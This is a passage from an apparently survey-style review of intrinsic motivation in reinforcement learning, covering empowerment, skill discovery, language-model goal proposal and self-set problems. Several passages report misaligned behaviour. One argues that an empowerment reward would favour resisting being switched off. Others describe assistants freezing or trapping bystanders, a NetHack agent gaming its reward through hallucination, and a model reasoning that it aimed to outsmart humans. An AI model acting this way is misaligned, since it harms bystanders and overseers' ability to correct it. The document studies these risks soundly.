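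Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, works through the same derivation for single actions and gives two reasons why the estimate falls short of empowerment. The network may guess badly, and the agent may not yet behave in the way that sends the most information. Belikov also explains why guessing the action from the outcome is easier than predicting the outcome. In a gridworld, only one action leads from a cell to a given neighbour, but an agent moving at random in the middle of a room could end up in any of four cells. A simple network that predicts a single average outcome would place the agent between them.

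The quantity inside the lower bound can also serve as an intrinsic reward:

r = log₂ q(z | s₀, s₊) − log₂ p(z)

The reward is positive if the network gives the correct skill more than its starting probability, and negative if it gives it less. Learning repeats three steps:

1. The agent picks a code at random and follows that skill.
2. The network learns to identify the skill from where the agent ended up.
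3. The skill policy learns to earn more reward, by going to places where the network can tell the skills apart.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof, adapted from earlier work, that these steps never reduce the mutual information if the network's guesses are exactly right after every round. The paper notes that neural networks don't meet this condition in practice.

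### From action sequences to skills that spread out

Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 paper, *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, brought the approach to reinforcement learning. Their network predicts the whole sequence of actions from the first and last states. This keeps the original definition of empowerment, in which the agent commits to its actions in advance, but longer sequences give the network more to predict.

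*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced the action sequences with skills that react to what happens. The network had to predict only the skill's code, however long the skill lasted. *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN, 2018) trained its network to identify the skill from the individual states that the agent visits, so the agent earns reward throughout the skill instead of only at the end.

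Recognisable skills can still be useless. Suppose an agent at S in the two-room gridworld learns four skills, which end in S, the cell to its right, the cell below it and the cell diagonally below. The network can identify every skill, so the agent sends 2 bits. That is the maximum for four skills, so the agent has no reason to leave the corner. With 64 skills it would have to reach 64 different cells, but they could all be in the left room.

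*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2024) gives skills a reason to keep moving. A neural network φ turns each state into a point on a learned map, and the code z is a direction on that map. The score of a move from s to s′ depends on

z · (φ(s′) − φ(s))

which is large when the agent has moved in the direction z. The eigenoptions of Machado and colleagues use a similar reward, the change in a smooth pattern from one state to the next. According to Ji and colleagues, earlier work found this form important for producing sustained behaviour that fills the available space.

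### Better skills or a better place to start

Mohamed and Rezende also trained an agent to move to states with high empowerment. Variational Intrinsic Control, DIAYN and METRA only improve what the agent can do from its starting state. They raise effective empowerment, which is the information the agent sends through its skills, but the agent has to move to a different state to raise its potential empowerment. Even with the best possible ten-step skills, an agent that starts at S can send only 6 bits, but it could send 7.24 bits if it first walked to the doorway.

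In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues describe potential empowerment in terms of the time an agent saves by committing to the right skill. If an agent has eight skills, each reaching a different place, and picks one at random each time, it needs eight attempts on average to reach a particular place. If it always uses the right skill, it needs one. The saving is log₂(8/1) = 3 bits, which is also how much information the choice of skill gives about where the agent ends up. The same formula applies to skills that sometimes miss their target. A doorway has high potential empowerment because the agent must commit to a direction there to reach either room quickly.

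A state with higher empowerment can still be a worse place to wait for an unknown task. Suppose one state has two skills that each reach a different outcome without fail. A second state has three skills, each of which reaches its intended outcome 80% of the time and each of the other two outcomes 10% of the time. The first state has an empowerment of 1 bit and the second only 0.66 bits. But if the outcomes have independent random rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent sees the rewards before choosing a skill, it earns 0.56 on average from the first state and 0.59 from the second, because the benefit of a third option outweighs the loss of reliability. Ji and colleagues make the same point with a similar comparison.

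### One policy to gain options and another to use them

Ji and colleagues developed *Skills Estimate Empowerment* (SEE), an algorithm that uses skill learning to seek potential empowerment. It trains two policies. The *skill policy* carries out whichever skill it is given. The *potential policy* is not given a skill, and learns to reach states where the skill policy can do many different things.

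Training repeats five steps, of which the first two make up one attempt:

1. The potential policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps. The state it reaches becomes s₀.
2. The agent draws a random skill, and the skill policy follows it from s₀ for the rest of the attempt, which is 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in Craftax-Classic.
3. A network learns to pick out the skill that was used from a batch of alternatives, based on s₀ and a later state. It scores each skill by how far the agent moved in that skill's direction on a learned map, as in METRA.
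4. The skill policy learns from a reward based on the network's score.
5. To estimate the empowerment of a state, the algorithm averages the value of starting eight random skills there. The potential policy receives this estimate as its reward.

Because of the hand-over in the second step, the agent practises its skills in the places the potential policy leads it to. When Ji and colleagues instead trained both policies from the ordinary starting state, the skills still worked from that state, but the potential policy no longer went consistently to useful places. It had no reliable estimates for states where the skills had never started.

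They first tested SEE in simulated robot tasks. In one, a four-legged robot shared a closed arena with a ball. The potential policy moved the robot to the middle of the arena, and the skills then took it in different directions. In another, a gripper worked with three blocks in a corner. The potential policy moved the gripper behind the blocks and kept it there, and the skills then used it to knock them in different directions.

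The comparison was with two earlier methods that seek potential empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende's and LatentGCE. LatentGCE learns a simplified model of the environment in which actions have linear effects, so a formula gives the empowerment directly. Both methods measure fixed action sequences, here of 30 and 100 steps. Neither learned to go to the centre of the arena, and both barely moved when empowerment covered the robot's whole state. When empowerment covered only the ball, LatentGCE sometimes reached it but kicked it into a corner, where the robot could do less with it.

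The size of SEE's advantage is uncertain because Ji and colleagues had to write their own version of Mohamed and Rezende's method and adapt LatentGCE from tasks that used images. They checked both versions on a pendulum and a ball in a box. LatentGCE correctly found that the pendulum has the most empowerment when upright and the ball in the centre, while Mohamed and Rezende's method found neither. These results matched earlier ones, so the versions were probably faithful to the originals, at least on small problems.

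### Wood, tools and shelter

Craftax-Classic has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. SEE gave the agent no reward for them. After a billion steps of training, the agent unlocked 7 or 8 per attempt, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explores with intrinsic reward alone.

The 5.5 comes from an earlier paper, so the two figures were not measured side by side. SEE also used an extra 0.9 simulated steps for every step counted, to train the network that identifies skills, bringing its total to about 1.9 billion steps.

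The number of achievements is also an imperfect sign that the agent is seeking empowerment. The full reward compares the score of the skill in use with the average score of other skills, which makes it a lower bound on mutual information. Ji and colleagues left out this comparison early in training because it discourages exploration, then phased it in. When they left it out permanently, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, but its value estimates no longer measured empowerment. When they included it from the start, the agent unlocked far fewer. Some of the progress therefore comes from an exploration bonus rather than accurate estimates of empowerment.

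In one attempt, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword within its 100 steps. Different skills then continued from that point and, between them, slept, made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace and defeated an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe the first stage as accruing power and the second as spending it.

Early in training, the agent also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. It learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons. A dead agent can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero, and staying alive is worthwhile because it preserves options. When Ji and colleagues instead gave an agent a reward of 1 for every step it survived, it learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

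Ji and colleagues found similar structures in all five training runs, but they chose which attempts to show and did not report how often the agent built a shelter or whether shelters kept it alive longer. The examples show that a reward for control can produce such behaviour in a large environment, but not that it does so reliably.

### Who decides what counts as control?

Empowerment appears to need no designer, because it depends only on what an agent can do and sense. But Ji and colleagues chose which variables counted as outcomes in each environment:

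| Environment | What counts as an outcome | What the potential policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and ball | All 42 measurements, including joint angles | Goes to the centre of the arena |
| Robot and ball | Position of the ball | Goes to the ball |
| Gripper and blocks | Positions of the three blocks | Goes to the blocks |
| Craftax-Classic | The 12 numbers in the inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools |

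The first two rows use the same robot and nearly the same arena. Rewarding the agent only for controlling the two numbers that give the ball's position was enough to change where the robot went. The agent still observed everything else.

In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues excluded health, hunger and thirst from the reward. An agent with full control over its health could lower it as well as raise it, so it might learn to injure itself. Restricting the reward to the inventory prevents this, but it also makes gathering materials an obvious way to earn reward, so the gathering is weaker evidence for the general theory than it first appears. Shelter building and fighting are better evidence, because the inventory contains no walls or enemies. The agent learned both because they affected what it could later collect or make.

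The choice is similar to a list of salient events but less specific, because a designer who chooses the inventory doesn't have to say which items are worth having or in what order to make them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice explicit by giving each agent a "sensor", a matrix that selects the parts of its future state it tries to control.

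In continuous environments, researchers must also decide how large a difference must be to count. Otherwise, a robot can score highly by reaching many nearly identical points. Ji and colleagues added random noise to the measurements while training the network, so the agent earned reward only for differences larger than the noise. They set the noise level separately for the robot and the blocks.

Even with noise, an agent with unlimited power could make its actions different enough that their effects were never confused. Salge and colleagues therefore also limit the power of the agent's actions, but the level of this limit can change which state has the most empowerment. Suppose one state gives the agent a single effect with strength 3, while another gives it two separate effects with strength 2 each. With noise of size 1 and a power of 0.1, the first state has more empowerment, at 0.46 bits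 compared with 0.26. When the power is raised to 10, the second state has more, at 4.39 bits compared with 3.25.

The form of the network also matters. When Ji and colleagues replaced the learned map with a more flexible network that could use any feature of the two states, the robot's skills in the ball task moved the ball to 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the original, and barely moved it by the end. In the arena task, the flexible network gave a higher estimate of empowerment than the original, although the robot behaved worse. A high estimate can therefore mean that the network has found tiny differences rather than that the agent has gained useful control, so Ji and colleagues also measured how close the robot came to the centre, the ball or the blocks.

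### Estimating empowerment from recordings

A robot may have thousands of hours of recorded experience before it starts to learn a new task. The methods above can't use these recordings directly, because they compare the skill an agent was trying to carry out with the result, and the recordings contain no skill codes. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure empowerment from such recordings.

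Their method learns where each skill would lead without running it. Let p_z(x | s, a) be the probability that skill z leads to state x at a randomly chosen later time, after the agent takes action a in state s. This probability obeys a rule much like the one behind Q-learning:

p_z(x | s, a) = (1 − γ) · [1 if s = x, otherwise 0] + γ · E[p_z(x | s′)]

Here s′ is the next state. A recorded move supplies s, a and s′, and the method's current estimate supplies the rest. The method applies the rule to many recorded moves, so it can piece together journeys that nobody recorded from start to finish. It trains 50 skills to lead to outcomes as different as possible, with a small penalty for actions unlike the recorded ones, and then calculates how much information the skills send.

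No one can calculate the true empowerment in such environments, so Garg and colleagues checked whether the estimates made sense. In a maze, the estimates were highest at the two main junctions and low in dead ends. They fell sharply at the entrance to a teleporter that sent the agent to a random exit. When a simulated robot kicked a ball away, the estimate dropped at once, then rose again as the robot walked back to the ball. Four earlier methods, adapted to recorded data, gave much less sensible maps, and one gave almost every state the highest possible score.

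Garg and colleagues then used the estimates to guide exploration. They trained a network to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere along a journey, and encouraged actions with a high prediction. An agent therefore gets as much credit for passing through a junction as for staying there. Rewarding the empowerment of every state would encourage the agent to stay at the junction, as it would at the doorway in the two-room gridworld.

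In tasks with a distant goal and little other feedback, this bonus helped the agent learn faster and perform better in five combinations of task and recorded data, and made little difference in the others. Adding it to two existing exploration methods also improved several results. This is some of the most direct evidence that empowerment can help with later tasks, though the estimates can cover only places in the recorded data.

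### Do people seek control?

Infants as young as three months will kick to move a mobile tied to their foot with a ribbon. In similar studies, infants kept acting after they had stopped watching the result and only glanced at it to check. They also smiled when their own actions caused an effect, but not when the same effect happened independently. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) uses these findings to argue that control is rewarding in itself and that seeking it helps children learn what causes what.

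They tested the idea on 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, using three imaginary machines that turned one star into another. The first machine always made stars of the same size. The second made large, medium or small stars depending on which slot the participant used. The third made stars of random sizes. Only the second machine combines control with variety, so it offers the most empowerment.

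When asked to make an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the correct slot on the second machine. Participants also chose a machine to keep:

| Purpose | Children who chose the second machine | Adults who chose it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Work, making new things | 49% | 75% |
| Play | 31% | 59% |

With three machines to choose from, random guessing would pick each one 33% of the time. The choices for work show that people recognise which machine gives them useful control, but that machine was also the best one for the job. The choices for play are a better test of whether people want control for its own sake. Adults still preferred the second machine for play, but children spread their choices almost evenly.

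In a second experiment, 66 children and 60 adults used one machine that let them control the star's size but set its brightness at random, and another that did the reverse. About 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the size machine to make bigger things, and most also chose the brightness machine to make brighter things. Participants could therefore identify the feature they controlled and ignore the random one, whereas Ji and colleagues' agents relied on their designers to make much of that choice.

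Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, studied 26 children and 24 adults playing Crafter for up to 20 minutes without being given a goal or a score. Players who unlocked more achievements tended to have higher empowerment and to visit a wider variety of states. The amount of new information they gained per action was not linked to achievement in the same way. The variety of states rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so variety may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment later.

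Lidayan and colleagues measured empowerment one step ahead, from the results of each player's own actions, and summed it over all states. A player who discovered more reliable ways to change things would automatically score higher. Most achievements in Crafter also mark changes that the player can control, so we should expect some correlation between empowerment and achievements. The researchers trained agents to seek variety, new information or the game's achievements, but none to seek empowerment. Their results do not show that players unlocked achievements because they wanted control.

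Lidayan and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment with *Little Alchemy*, a game about combining elements, in which people preferred items they could use to make many others. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies that linked low empowerment with frustration and high empowerment with better performance. People probably find control rewarding, but these studies do not show that the brain calculates anything like channel capacity.

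### Power for the agent and power for others

An agent rewarded for control has a reason to collect resources and avoid anything that would stop it. In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues' agent learned to collect resources and escape enemies. No one in the game could switch the agent off, so the researchers did not test whether it would resist. But once an agent has learned that being switched off ends its influence, the same reward would favour preventing that.

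The concern also applies to agents with other rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetry assumptions about the environment and the possible rewards, optimal agents tend to prefer actions that keep many future options open. An agent with an empowerment reward seeks options even without those assumptions, because its designers reward it for having them.

How an agent's pursuit of empowerment affects other agents can depend on their relative strength. Shah and colleagues simulated two agents joined by a tendon, each choosing actions to increase its own empowerment and treating the other's actions as noise. Agents of similar strength cooperated, but when one was stronger, it dominated the other. When the 125 agents in a simulated flock each sought their own empowerment, they split into two groups moving in opposite directions.

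Some researchers have proposed rewarding an agent for somebody else's empowerment. An assistant could then help a person without knowing what the person wants, by keeping doors open, clearing obstacles or fetching tools. One version counts the choices available to the other person. This approach avoids acting on a wrong guess about the person's goal, but it can still give the person useless control, as in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of the seven switches.

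Helping one person can also take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built grids of 5 by 5 cells containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then measured how much influence the bystander's actions had over the next three steps, and compared this with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the percentage of 100 random layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence:

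| What the assistant could do | Increase user's empowerment | Infer user's goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large for that. The assistant that inferred the user's goal learned to freeze the bystander whenever the bystander might get in the way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-seeking assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already allowed for one who moved at random.

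The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because moving it did not help the user. No assistant was rewarded for harming the bystander. The comparison with a random assistant does not show whether the bystander would have been better off with no assistant at all, because a random assistant also moves boxes and may free people by accident.

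Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 106 layouts where the original empowerment-seeking assistant had reduced the bystander's influence. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. To use this reward, someone has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment, and the assistant has to know what actions every bystander can take.

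## Can a language model say which goals are worth learning?

Ji and colleagues' agent learned to make tools in Craftax-Classic after its designers chose the inventory as what it should control. A language model could make such choices instead. It has learned from a huge amount of text in which people describe what they do, so it can predict that keys open doors and that people don't drink trees. People rely on the same knowledge when they play an unfamiliar video game. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people explore much less well without this knowledge.

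In the two-room gridworld, a language model told "you are in a room with a doorway in the east wall" might well propose going through the doorway before the agent has made a move. But if the description is "column 4, row 7", the model has almost no information for choosing a goal. Even a good proposal doesn't shorten the agent's first random search for the doorway if the reward comes only on arrival.

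### Goals from a description of the scene

Du and colleagues' method, ELLM, asks a language model for goals at every step. They tested it in a modified version of Crafter, where the agent could attempt many pointless actions, such as eating a zombie. The method works as follows:

1. A program called a captioner describes in words what the agent can see and what it is carrying.
2. The language model receives this description and a list of verbs the agent can use, and suggests goals. The method discards any goal that the agent has already achieved in the same attempt.
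3. After the agent acts, a second captioner describes what happened.
4. A neural network converts this caption and each suggested goal into lists of numbers, which are similar if the meanings are similar. The agent's reward is the highest similarity between the caption and any goal, or zero if none passes a threshold.

About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 14% didn't fit the situation, 16% made no sense and 5% were impossible under the game's rules. The agent guided by these suggestions unlocked about 6 achievements per attempt, while agents that only looked for novelty unlocked fewer than 3. An agent that received rewards for every sensible goal from a hand-written list unlocked 9.

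The language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone. An omission like this can keep the agent from ever learning a skill that many others depend on, which is worse than losing some time to a bad suggestion.

### Rewards from comparing events

Judging a suggestion is often easier than coming up with one, so in *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) asked a language model only to compare events. They used NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. Between 10% and 20% of the game's screens show a short message, such as "The door opens."

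The language model read pairs of messages and chose the better one, or neither. A small neural network then learned a score r for each message, so that the probability of the model preferring message 1 to message 2 was

P(1 preferred to 2) = eʳ¹ / (eʳ¹ + eʳ²)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The agent received the score as its intrinsic reward, reduced each time the same message reappeared in a game. The agent no longer needed the language model while it played, so this takes much less computation than asking the model for goals at every step.

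An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent rushed down to levels where monsters soon killed it, while the Motif agent fought more and lived longer. The language model also ranked messages about opening doors highly. A door matters mainly for what lies behind it, so rewarding the agent for opening one gives it credit before it finds anything new. The method still depended partly on the score, because the messages came from games played by an agent learning to maximise it.

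In one task, the agent earned an extrinsic reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward added, it succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a particular monster, eat its body, which causes hallucinations, and wait until another monster looked like the oracle, which counted as success. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone never learned to do this. When the researchers reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real oracle.

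### From a described skill to an option

Motif produces a single reward for a whole game, and that reward, like an evolved one, doesn't define when to stop. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) used language models to build complete options. People described five skills: exploring a level, finding the way up, finding the way down, trading with shopkeepers and using altars to identify items. Motif's method turned each description into a reward, from which the agent learned the option's policy. A second language model wrote code for where each option could start and when it should stop.

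Given a new task in words, the language model wrote a program that chose among the five options, with no further training. The agent reached the Gnomish Mines, a part of the dungeon, in 46% of games, compared with 9% for a Motif agent trained specifically for that task. A language model that chose every move itself reached the Mines in 0.1% of games.

The agent had to practise all five skills within the same game. When it practised each skill in separate games, most never developed, because it seldom came across a shopkeeper or an altar without first exploring and finding the stairs.

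The researchers, not MaestroMotif, chose the skills, and they trace the two staircase skills to earlier work on bottlenecks. A staircase connects two levels much as a doorway connects two rooms.

### Tasks that are learnable but dull

An agent that practises whatever it is currently improving at can spend all its time on trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, after it has learned to collect one. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to filter out such tasks. It first gives each task a weight based on learning progress, the recent rate at which the agent's success is changing. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the language model then labels the others as interesting or boring, and the system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

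In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time:

| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 |

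The language model's judgements worked about as well as a perfect filter. But the boring tasks were obvious repeats, so the experiment mainly shows that a language model can recognise repetition. It gives less evidence about whether the model can tell which of two very different skills will be useful.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the fixed list. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when the system added random tasks and used learning progress alone. As the number of tasks grows, they no longer all fit in the language model's input, so *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) compares each new task with only the most similar ones in its archive before judging whether it is interesting.

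### Skills written as programs

Language models have improved much since these experiments, and researchers now give them more to do. In *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), a language model reads a game's source code and writes skills as short programs. Each program contains a test for success and a list of conditions, with another skill to use if a condition is not met.

For example, the skill "craft a stone pickaxe" requires wood, stone and a nearby crafting table. If the agent has no stone, the program switches to "mine stone". If the agent lacks a wooden pickaxe too, "mine stone" switches to "craft a wooden pickaxe". The agent repeats this check at every step, so it always practises the first thing it can do now, and it earns a reward for each stage. The language model only has to specify what is new about a skill, because earlier skills cover the rest.

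A second call to the language model checks that each proposed skill is correct, feasible and new. The agent then tries to learn it, and the skill enters the archive only if the success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points.

Bornemann and colleagues compared the results with ELLM and OMNI, after removing all mention of the game's achievements from the material the language model received. They also tested a version in which each program listed every step in a fixed order. The table shows success rates across the 22 achievements of Craftax-Classic and 98 kitchen tasks:

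| Method | Craftax, median | Craftax, mean | Kitchen, median | Kitchen, mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ELLM | 8.1% | 39.8% | 0% | 22.0% |
| OMNI | 15.8% | 39.2% | 0% | 20.1% |
| CODE-SHARP, fixed steps | 38.9% | 44.2% | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| CODE-SHARP | 94.8% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 56.1% |

The medians exaggerate the difference. In Craftax, CODE-SHARP's median is six times OMNI's, but its mean is only 1.7 times as high, because all three methods learn the easy achievements. CODE-SHARP improves most on achievements that require long chains of steps. Its agent made iron tools more than 94% of the time and mined diamonds 16% of the time. Results from the fixed-step version show that much of this improvement comes from how the programs fit together, not just from better ideas about what to learn. The comparison with ELLM is also uneven, because Bornemann and colleagues reused suggestions that an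 earlier language model had generated for Craftax.

In a longer run on a larger version of the game, the system discovered about 90 skills. One rewarded the agent for walking to the edge of a lit area in a dark mine, and another for placing a torch there. The agent explored the mine by repeating these two skills. When a language model combined its skills, the agent scored 50.5 on four new tests. An agent trained on the game's own rewards and then on each test scored about the same, 47.9. All agents in this experiment had protection from dying early.

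### When the language model sets its own problems

In the systems so far, a language model chooses goals for a separate agent, but it can also choose problems for itself. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model as both a proposer, which writes programming problems, and a solver, which answers them. Training started from one trivial program that returns its own input, and used no problems written by people.

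Each problem involves a program, an input and the output the program produces. The solver must predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples. For the first two tasks, the proposer supplies the program and input, and a computer runs the program to get the output, so the answer is correct even if the model could not have worked it out. The computer also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs.

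The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

- 0 if p = 0 or p = 1;
- 1 − p otherwise.

The proposer earns nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for four in eight. The reward therefore favours problems that the solver can barely solve. To discourage repetition, the proposer also sees a few earlier problems and instructions to write something different.

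A model with 7 billion parameters, already specialised in code, improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its final score was 1.8 points above that of the best model of the same size trained on problems collected by people. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with the improvement rising from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

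The proposer's reward contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average score for another 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. When they stopped showing the proposer earlier problems, it fell to 43.8. The model could write useful problems without being trained to. Variety in the problems mattered more than rewarding the proposer for difficulty.

A better reward may make training the proposer more worthwhile. *INFUSER* (2026) rewards the proposer according to how much each question would improve the solver on a target set of problems. An 8-billion-parameter proposer trained this way worked better for mathematics and coding than an untrained 32-billion-parameter one. But someone has to choose the target problems, so the reward again depends on a task from outside.

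### How self-set problems go bad

A computer can check a program's output, but many questions can't be checked this way. R-Zero, a related system for mathematics problems, has the solver answer each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. The proposer gets the highest reward when about half of the answers agree. However, a question with missing information can also produce disagreement, so it may look like one of the right difficulty.

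Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round of training to 39.5% in the fifth. The share was lower still, at 27.6%, among fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions with a middling level of agreement. To test whether invalid questions harmed learning, they trained two copies of a model on the same 766 valid questions plus 507 invalid ones, which were repaired for only one of the copies. The copy trained on the repaired questions scored 49.9 on mathematics tests, compared with 46.5 for the other.

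The questions also became repetitive. Three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but the proposer could avoid much of the penalty by rephrasing the same problem. Its similarity test split the most common type into 22 groups.

Li and colleagues' system, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions. It also compares each new question with eight others from the same batch and gives no reward if any of them is the same type of problem. A question has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing this comparison if 10% of the batch is the same type, and a 6% chance if 30% is. After ten rounds, a model trained with R-Zero had dropped 11.6 points from its starting score, while one trained with R-Quest had gained 5.8.

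R-Quest needed a stronger language model to label the questions used to teach its solver what "invalid" means. That training alone raised the score by only 0.9 points, so most of the gain came later, from problems R-Quest generated for itself.

Other systems take their problems or answers from a source outside the model. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), SPICE writes questions and reference answers from documents, and R-Few uses examples labelled by people. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives both proposer and solver a search engine. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem in words along with code that solves it, and the solver must reconstruct the code from the words alone.

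### Where human text is a poor guide

A language model learns what is interesting from people, so it may overlook skills that are useful to a machine but that nobody writes about. The tests used so far would hardly reveal this, because they measure achievements that people chose and so favour agents that share human interests. People's judgements also differ. In a tidying task, Du and colleagues' language model put a vase on the living-room table, which the test counted as wrong.

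Zhang and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse. Researchers have tried many formulas for novelty and diversity, and agents keep finding trivial ways to score highly on them. Zhang and colleagues expect agents to exploit a language model's judgements too if trained hard enough to satisfy them, and suggest collecting new human judgements as training goes on. Zhao and colleagues give a reason to want less human influence: problems set by people may have little to teach a system that has surpassed them. They also warn that a model choosing its own problems still needs oversight. One of their models wrote in its reasoning that its aim was to outsmart both machines and less intelligent humans.

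An agent can deal with unreachable goals fairly well by trying each goal and dropping it if it makes no progress. This can also reject a goal that only needs more practice. Checking whether the agent has achieved a goal is harder. When Du and colleagues tested a captioner trained on human descriptions, its captions often described achievements that had not happened, though the agent still learned reasonably well.

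Some skills are hard to put into words. Du and colleagues give the example of fine movements in handling objects, where a goal such as "turn your wrist a little" is too vague to be much use. Eigenoptions and empowerment estimates don't depend on language, so they could provide goals where a language model can't.

### Discovery, or a longer list?

All this can reasonably be called hardwiring. The language model's knowledge came from people and was in place before the agent took its first step, just like the playroom's list of events. People also decide what the language model gets to see. NetHack's programmers chose which events produce a message, and Du and colleagues' captioner names the objects that matter in Crafter. CODE-SHARP reads source code in which the game's designers specified everything a player can make. When CODE-SHARP has less access to such information, its performance depends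 heavily on what the language model learned in training.

On the other hand, no one wrote down the goal of placing a torch at the edge of the light. The system produced it from the game's rules and the skills the agent already had. Animals also start with interests they did not choose, and people learn much of what is worth doing from other people. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues count using language models as a form of discovery, alongside learning from the agent's own experience and from recorded data.

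In practice, these systems differ in whether the agent's experience can correct the language model. In ELLM it cannot, so the wooden pickaxe stays off the list however long the agent plays. In CODE-SHARP, experience can remove a bad proposal and help to revise a poor one, but it cannot add a skill that the language model never proposes. Absolute Zero goes further, because training changes the proposer as well as the solver, though only within the three kinds of problem that its designers chose.

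## How should an agent decide when to learn what?

A language model can propose far more goals than an agent has time to practise. The agent has to choose which goal to try next, recognise when more practice is no longer worth the time, and give up on goals it cannot learn. People face the same choices from infancy. *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Real World Sensorimotor Skills with Developmental Constraints* (Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan, 2013) describes a one-year-old with a book, who could learn to throw it into different boxes, to predict which picture comes next, or to tell what noise the pages make when they tear. Every other object in the house offers as many possibilities, and even in an empty room the child could keep finding new things to do with its own body.

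### Scoring three activities

Suppose a robot can throw a ball into a bucket, guess the result of a coin flip or stack two blocks. Over its recent attempts, its success rate stayed at 0.95 for the ball and 0.5 for the coin, and rose from 0.2 to 0.5 for the blocks. If p is the current success rate, the robot could score the activities in three ways:

| Activity | Success rate | Failure rate, 1 − p | Medium difficulty, p(1 − p) | Learning progress |
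|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ball | stays at 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Coin | stays at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Blocks | 0.2 rising to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

The failure rate stands in for prediction error, since a robot that expects to succeed is surprised whenever it fails. The medium-difficulty score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time. Both scores currently rate the coin as highly as the blocks, but once the robot can stack the blocks 95% of the time, the blocks' scores fall to 0.05 while the coin's stay the same. The robot then guesses coin flips forever. This is the *random-event trap*, and the playroom agent's "boredom" doesn't protect against it, because a random event never becomes predictable. The failure rate also gives an impossible activity the highest possible score, although the medium-difficulty score, p(1 − p), gives it zero.

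*Learning progress*, the recent rate at which the agent's performance or prediction on a goal improves, picks out only the blocks, because it is zero for anything the robot has mastered, cannot do, or can do only by luck. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that, unlike a rule that prefers intermediate difficulty, it needs no thresholds for what counts as intermediate, because the agent can look for the activity with the most progress.

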